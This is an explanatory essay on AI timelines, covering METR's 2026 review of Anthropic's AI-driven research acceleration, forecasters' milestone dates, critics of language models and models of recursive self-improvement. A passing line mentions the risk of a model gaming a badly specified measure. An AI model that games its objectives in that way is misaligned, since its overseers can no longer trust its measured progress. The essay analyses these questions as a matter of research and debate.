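OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters a lot. OpenAI later reported that in October, agents working alone completed only about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Their success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that people "remain a core part of the AI research loop".

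OpenAI's researchers clearly value AI tools. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers show how useful researchers find the agents, but they don't measure how much faster the agents make OpenAI's models improve.

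The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct test of agents' research ability, which METR based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. METR gave six models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but many were not very original.

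People had already found the easy improvements in this contest, so the remaining ones may be unusually hard to find. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's. Agents are already good at carrying out research that someone has planned, but less good at coming up with promising new ideas.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold for when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI systems help build more capable successors. In August 2026, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk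 Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier version of this assessment in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions. One weakness was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research showing that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

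From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz, who quotes their report at length, lists what they could inspect:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with samples of the tasks
- records of improvements in algorithms and of computing power used for training
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to progress
- surveys of how much AI helped each team
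- the amount of code written and the money spent on running agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

They also interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who study this question. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

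Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier estimate, made without the newest data, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain.

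METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it continued. METR was very uncertain how much AI contributed, but its best guess was about 80% of the current acceleration.

These figures suggest that AI has made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raised that to twice the old pace. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may depend on whether it compares its current pace with its old one or with the pace it would have reached without AI. Cotra read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought Anthropic had crossed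 it.

The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide ones. For example, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the rest, all the work together would take about half as long.

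METR also gave reasons why its main estimate could be too high or too low, which are included in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of parts of the report. The acceleration could be smaller than it looks because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated practical gains. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

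The most serious criticism is that outsiders can't see important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admitted that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports calls for at least the US Congress to see the full version, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

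Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

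Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome signs of fast progress. But the company's published estimates were lower than METR's. In a separate review, METR found that the public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models. These facts don't replace the missing evidence, but they make deliberate exaggeration less likely.

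### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones ending in superintelligence. An *Automated Coder* is AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can take over AI research as a whole, and a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can automate all white-collar work.

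The group's model, presented in *AI Futures Model* (2025), originally relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Forecasters choose the horizon they think such a system would need, then use the past relationship between horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute would be needed to reach it. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute.

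If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings three doublings of the horizon, and an Automated Coder is ten doublings away, reaching it would take about 2,000 times as much effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, that would take three years and four months, or 20 months if AI assistance made effective compute grow twice as fast. This is why METR's finding mattered so much to the group's forecasts.

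The required horizon is largely a matter of judgement. Choosing a working year instead of a working month adds 3.6 doublings, or 14 months at four months per doubling. The group also allows for doublings to get faster. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months. An infinite horizon means that longer tasks stop being harder for the machine than for a skilled person. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, covers when this might happen.

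The model's dates for milestones after the Automated Coder depend mainly on *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be worthwhile. METR's tasks give little information about this ability, so forecasters have more room to disagree about those dates.

In 2026 the group added coding speed-up and revenue to the model. Forecasters can use either measure much as they use the time horizon, by extending its trend to the level they would expect once an Automated Coder exists. Revenue has the advantage of measuring what customers will pay for useful work, rather than performance on tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. At these rates, a hundredfold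 increase would take about four years, three years and just over two years respectively. However, revenue can also rise quickly without any advance in capability if more companies adopt the same model.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI that automates coding, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year. Its dates were earlier than some of its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing, but had moved to 2028 by publication.

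| Milestone | *AI 2027* scenario (April 2025) | Model (December 2025) | Forecasters (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2027 | May 2031 | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | – | likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | – | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | late 2027 | July 2034 | – |

The scenario called a milestone similar to the Automated Coder the "superhuman coder". The model's dates come from 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article on a Japanese technology site. Its headline calls the Automated Coder "AGI", although a system could automate coding without matching people at other work. The Independent listed Kokotajlo's "around 2030" alongside 2027 for the original scenario and 2034 for superintelligence, without saying which milestone he meant. Someone who read the three dates as successive forecasts of the same event would think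 the group had postponed it by seven years.

With its new model, the group forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than it had with its earlier one. It said this was largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. 一色 instead emphasises shortages of electricity and chips. Kokotajlo moved the dates earlier again in his next update, in April 2026, noting that the group had said it would revise them in both directions.

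METR's November report led to the biggest change in the forecasts. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz. All the group's forecasters now thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo had given the acceleration that since occurred only about a 4% chance. The group calculated that, if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

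The forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the easiest to compare with other surveys because it resembles the AGI question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in the spring. The median expert's answers implied roughly a 5% chance by the end of 2030, while the AI Futures forecasters gave 35% to 65% for a date three years earlier. The panel answered before Astra and the METR report, but even the forecasters' lowest figure is about seven times the panel's.

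Mowshowitz took METR's report seriously but did not change his forecast as much. He called superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked why anyone needed to hear from METR what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One answer is that METR had less reason than the companies to exaggerate. But the AI Futures Project said the report influenced its new dates more than anything else, so those dates depend heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its research is moving.

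## Why do others expect it later, or not from language models?

People who doubt that LLMs will transform society within a few years often disagree about why. Some think LLMs lack something essential and that transformation will require a different kind of system. Others think that even very capable systems will change society slowly, because organisations take decades to adapt. Others expect a transformation but think that specific obstacles, such as models' inability to learn on the job, will delay it. A person can hold one of these views without holding the others. LeCun, for example, calls LLMs a dead end, yet in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI might take several years to a decade, and that this hardly differed from Altman's estimate.

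### Can a text predictor understand the world?

One of LeCun's arguments is that an LLM's errors build up. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. LeCun concluded in 2023 that the design could not be fixed.

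The formula stops working if a model can notice and fix its mistakes, as reasoning models often do. If the model fixes 99% of them, the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer rises to about 90%. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, because the Lean software rejected every invalid step and Claude could try again. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Few jobs have a checker like this, so LeCun's argument still has some force for work where nobody can tell a step was wrong until much later.

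His deeper objection is that text leaves out most of what there is to learn about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large model. But children born blind receive none of this visual data and still grow up to reason normally, so its quantity can't be what matters most.

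LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen next, including as a result of its own actions. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves. His design therefore uses one network, E, to turn each scene into a short numerical summary, and another, P, to predict the next summary. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

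where x is the present scene, a is an action and y is the scene that follows. It needs an extra safeguard, because an E that gave every scene the same summary would make the error zero. To plan, the system searches for actions whose predicted result is close to its goal. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system of this kind that had learned from more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. That is good evidence for the method in simple physical tasks, but no world model has yet matched the range of work that LLMs do.

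LeCun's predictions about what LLMs could not do have fared badly. In January 2022 he said that even a far larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later models answered such questions easily. That doesn't show they could control a robot that has to push a table, but LeCun had predicted they would fail to answer correctly.

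Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a critic of the 2023 pause letter, argued in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, which produced nonsense.

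Models can now give sensible advice about the bear, so the thought experiment was a poor guide to what they would be able to write. Bender replies that readers supply the meaning themselves, because people automatically imagine a mind behind fluent text. That could be true however good the text becomes, so her argument gives little reason to expect models to fail at any particular job. Bender and Koller also accepted that a system might learn something of the meaning of computer code from tests that show what a program should do with given inputs. This exception has become important because companies now train models heavily on such tests.

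Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasises the role of the body more. In a 2021 paper on why AI keeps turning out to be harder than its researchers expect, she named four common fallacies, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She argued that human understanding grows out of acting in the world and having needs and emotions. Proving the Riemann hypothesis evidently did not require a body. Mitchell's argument seems most relevant to nursing, plumbing and other jobs that involve physical skill or close contact with people, so it bears more on the full automation of labour than on AI that does computer work.

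### Unreliable systems that keep improving

Marcus mainly objects that LLMs learn statistical patterns instead of dependable rules, so nobody can predict when they will fail. In his March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that larger networks alone would not produce trustworthy reasoning. That December he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and commit foolish errors.

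He was right about GPT-4's errors, but progress did not stall generally. Both sides can find support in OpenAI's tests of its agents on its own research tasks. Success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, but still reached only 35%. Naam adds that data from inside Google also show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. His comparison uses little data from Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models but has not published similarly detailed figures.

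Newer models are not always more useful either. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits Marcus's point that ability and dependability are different.

An unreliable agent can still be worth using if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed job, using the agent takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average, which saves time whenever c is less than pT. With a success rate of 35% on a six-hour job, checking has to take less than about two hours. This assumes that the checker spots every failure, which Marcus would dispute. In medicine or law, the harm from a single unnoticed error may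 outweigh all the time saved.

Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. In July 2025 he argued that models which run code as part of their reasoning had vindicated him. The Riemann proof, written by a neural network and checked by Lean, is a good example of this combination. But he had presented it as a change of direction for the field, whereas companies achieved it by training LLMs to use software tools. If their approach counts as vindication, his criticism of pure LLMs is little evidence of how soon the systems that companies actually build will reach AGI.

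### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar problems

Chollet, whose definition of intelligence as efficient learning appears above, thinks that a high score on a familiar task proves little, because developers can achieve one with enough training data. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that were meant to make this difficult. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

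For years the results supported Chollet. Language models became far larger between 2020 and 2024, but their scores rose only from about zero to 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public puzzle set, but not on the hidden puzzles used for scoring. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He suggested that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning for each puzzle, instead of relying only on patterns from training. He did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

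His foundation has released two harder versions since then.

| Version | Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | infer a rule from a few grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7–87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | harder puzzles that combine several rules | about 3% (o3, spring 2025) | about 54% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (preview July 2025) | learn a new game without instructions | 0% (leading models, preview) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

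Chollet has been right that the best models of the day could fail a test that people find manageable. But each time, later models overcame the failure, and they did so much faster on later versions of the test than on the first.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from different *harnesses*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. The standard harness, which produced the lower score, discards the model's reasoning after each move, so the model may work out that a red key opens a red door and then have to work it out again a few moves later. The other harness keeps the reasoning.

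The lower score is better for comparing models, since every company's model plays under the same conditions. The higher score seems a fairer answer to Chollet's original question of whether a system can cope with something unfamiliar, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Most of the models' apparent difficulty with unfamiliar tasks therefore came from a lack of memory. But this memory lasts only for the game. The model's parameters stay the same, so it doesn't gain experience from finishing a hundred games, as a person would.

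A model can also score well by reasoning differently from people. In 2025 Mitchell and her colleagues gave models a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. On puzzles presented as text, o3 was about as accurate as people, but it relied more often than they did on surface features of the grids that happened to give the right answer. These shortcuts may fail when a puzzle changes slightly. This weakens the case that ARC scores measure humanlike abstraction, though such shortcuts would be unlikely to work across 17 million lines of Lean code.

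Chollet has changed his forecast more than his theory. In 2025 he shortened his estimate for AGI from ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to new problems. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated Chollet's earlier charge that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet said this in June 2024, six months before o3, complaining that OpenAI had led companies to stop publishing their research and that enthusiasm for LLMs had drawn attention away from other ideas.

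### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that does not depend on any flaw in LLMs. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, acting on its own and potentially superintelligent.

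They argue that invention, application and adoption each have their own limits on how fast they can go, and that inventing models faster does not remove the limits on the other two. Invention produces a new method, such as a more capable model. To apply it, companies have to build products that handle the details and failures of a particular job. Adoption takes longest, because organisations have to retrain staff, change how they work and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

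Electric motors are their main historical example. Factory owners first used one large motor to replace the steam engine that drove all their machines through shafts and belts, and gained little. Productivity rose substantially only after they rebuilt factories around small motors on individual machines, about forty years after the first power stations opened. In safety-critical work, regulation and the need for evidence slow adoption further.

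The argument is therefore hard to test with a new model's scores. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. An impressive model would not refute them either, because they have argued since May 2025 that no level of capability will bring sudden effects across society, as they summarise their essay on AGI in *At a glance*. Better evidence would be how quickly organisations change and how much more they produce.

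Software companies are the most advanced test, because they adopted AI early and face few legal barriers. Narayanan, replying to Anthropic's September 2026 figures on automation, recalled that a year earlier many people had expected an explosion of software once AI wrote nearly all the code. He said many companies and teams had since roughly reached that point, but they still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. He added that it was unclear whether users were better off. If he is right, AI can take over almost all of a task without transforming the business around it.

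Anthropic, where the amount of merged code has risen much more, could be an exception or just further along. The speed of spending is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Todd's revenue estimates suggest that customers have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors, partly because it runs on computers they already own. However, revenue doesn't measure how much more customers produce as a result.

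Early evidence from other industries showed modest effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, using surveys from 2023 and 2024 linked to government records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, and the study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Those workers had access to far weaker models than those available in 2026, so the results don't establish how AI affects work now.

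Forecasts for 2030 also suggest gradual change. If AI assisted with 18% of American working hours, as LEAP's median expert expected, and reduced the time that work took by a quarter, it would save 4.5% of all working time. That is a large gain for a single technology, but far short of an industrial revolution in four years. This calculation leaves out the possibility of AI doing whole jobs without a person, which would make the result much larger.

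Narayanan doubts that this will happen soon. He expects people to hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the necessary but hard-to-define work between tasks. He predicts that even automating every task in most office jobs would bring no sudden change. For example, he, Kapoor and Justin Curl argued in a February 2026 essay that AI would not automatically make legal services cheaper, partly because opposing lawyers can use the time they save to produce more documents for each other to answer.

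The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research itself. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain thousands of people before it changes how it works, but an AI company can give its own researchers a new model the day it is ready, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't hold it back. Narayanan argued in September that automating research tasks need not speed up progress, since productivity is easy to measure but people recognise real scientific progress only in hindsight. He added that researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas. Six weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. The report relied largely on benchmark scores, so it does not show that users or science have gained as much. Still, at Anthropic at least, automation and faster measured progress seem to have occurred at the same time.

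### Learning on the job, data, compute and robots

People who expect a transformation but name a particular bottleneck have changed their minds more than either of the other groups. The bottleneck they name most often is *continual learning*. Employees get better over months by remembering corrections and learning a company's habits. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so its only information about a particular job is what fits into its input. It can keep written notes, but these miss much of what people learn through practice. In June 2025, Patel, the podcaster, compared relying on such notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each new student written instructions based on the last student's mistakes. He thought at the time that AI had an even chance of learning on the job as well as people do by 2032.

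He now expects more capable AI than he did before, and expects it sooner. In the autumn of 2026 he predicted that by 2030 AI would be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counts him among those who revised their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic.

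In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that the weakness is still there and that models remain worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, he says, can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. But he has changed his mind about how much this matters. He now argues that AI research resembles mathematics in having many results that a computer can check, so models may become excellent at it before they can do most other jobs, and then help to find the learning ability they lack. He imagines a single year bringing as much progress as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

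Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that this skips the hardest part, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game and then building the data for it. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as the error in predicting unseen text or the time it takes to master a new video game. The uneven results so far partly support Wu. Mowshowitz thinks the models that produced new mathematics are still "remarkably bad" at writing, and nobody has an agreed score for good prose.

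Data could also limit progress. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in text prediction than better designs did. Patel says most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so AI could probably speed it up more easily than if experts in every field had to write the data. But the finding covers only the first stage of training. Teaching a model to run a building site may depend more on records that no one has collected.

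Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the continual-learning argument in October 2025, when he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away because models could not remember what people taught them and were poor at using computers. In September 2026 Karpathy, who now works at Anthropic, said he "loved" Amodei's call to slow the pace of development, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. He gave no date for AGI in that endorsement, and someone who still expects it in the mid-2030s could have good reason to support a slower pace.

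Ege Erdil has emphasised compute and physical work. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, argued that each major new ability had so far needed roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute. At fourfold growth a year, that takes five years. Growth at that rate can't last much beyond 2030, because the spending would take up too large a share of the economy. They thought several abilities were still missing, so full automation would depend on the slower growth in chips, power and investment that followed. Patel summarised their view as timelines of "2045+" with no plausible intelligence explosion. They still expected explosive economic growth eventually, and had founded a company, Mechanize, to automate all work. Patel is an investor in it.

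### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, appeared with Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Three years earlier, they and Cotra had compared forecasts in a written discussion of when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Erdil later said in an Epoch AI conversation that the three were about a factor of three apart.

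| Date | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | remote jobs automatable by about 2027 | remote jobs automatable by about 2063 |
| Spring 2025 | AGI by 2028 | 2045 or later |
| November 2026 | AI research fully automated, probably in 2027 | full automation by 2040 |

Although the milestones differ, Kokotajlo's dates have barely moved in three years, while Erdil's median is now more than two decades earlier. If Erdil's "full automation" includes physical jobs, his view has shifted even more, because he now gives an earlier date for something harder.

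In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) was surprised by how much the researchers agreed. He described their main disagreement as how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. By his account, Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil himself gave a slightly lower estimate of 10–20% over the next three years.

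A 20% chance is odds of one to four, so to move from 20% to 50%, or even odds, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely in a world where the explosion is coming as in one where it isn't. Starting from 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely, which a single surprising year could provide.

They disagree mostly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will reach this point in 2027, and expects its remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to "melt away" afterwards as progress speeds up. Erdil doubts that AI could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, fast enough to fit ten years of progress into about six months. Naam is more sceptical still, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five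 to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

Erdil is the sceptic in this conversation, but he expects dramatic change sooner than many experts do. His 10–20% was for something more extreme than AGI, yet it is well above the 3–5% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 implied by the answers of LEAP's median expert. Part of the difference may be due to evidence that appeared after the panel answered.

He also doesn't represent every critic in this section. Kokotajlo debated Narayanan in June 2025 in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), whose title contrasted runaway superintelligence with normal technology. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They disagree with Kokotajlo about what capable AI would do to the world, and agreeing on dates would not resolve that.

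Erdil and Kokotajlo ended with predictions for 2027. Patel summarized Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence that year, which is a stronger claim than the odds Kokotajlo gave in the opening minutes for automated research. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Doing both would require learning unfamiliar games and handling physical objects, two of the things critics have most often said LLMs could not do.

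## Would AI that does AI research cause a sudden acceleration?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a question that dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If the return is low, progress could slow down even if every machine designs a better successor.

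### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A company can improve its models by training them on more chips or by finding better algorithms, which give the same ability for less computation. A better model can then help find the next algorithm. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Most ideas also need to be tested in experiments that tie up expensive chips.

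A simple model shows how these forces balance. Let r be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that it does twice as much research per month once efficiency has doubled. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast, so the time required changes by a factor of

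2^(1/r) / 2.

If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take:

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | fades |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | holds steady |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | speeds up |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No physical system could do that, so real progress would run into some limit first, though perhaps only after several doublings.

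Naam, the critic of fast forecasts, relied on something like the first row in 2014. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question resembles the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a series of factors that nobody knows precisely.

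### How strong is the loop now?

People still do much of the research, so doubling efficiency does not yet double the amount of research that gets done. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the real effect. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens when

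r × s × c > 1.

Here s is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used. c, which they put at 6.5, measures how many points better algorithms add, and corresponds to about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency.

They took r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. That means s has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

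Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the strength of the loop was at most 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6. At that strength, if outside inputs had stopped growing, successive doublings of efficiency would have taken roughly 12, 16, 21 and 28 months.

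The answer depends a lot on r. One estimate in the paper, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which the rough estimate of 9% already exceeds. But research inputs may have grown faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect s to rise and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

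Naam's September estimate was that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas these figures suggest less than twice as strong. The difference matters even below the threshold, because a weak loop still speeds up progress while companies keep adding people and chips. Write L for the product r × s × c. Each gain makes possible another gain L times as large, which makes possible one L² times as large, and so on. In the long run the pace rises by a factor of

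1 + L + L² + … = 1/(1 − L).

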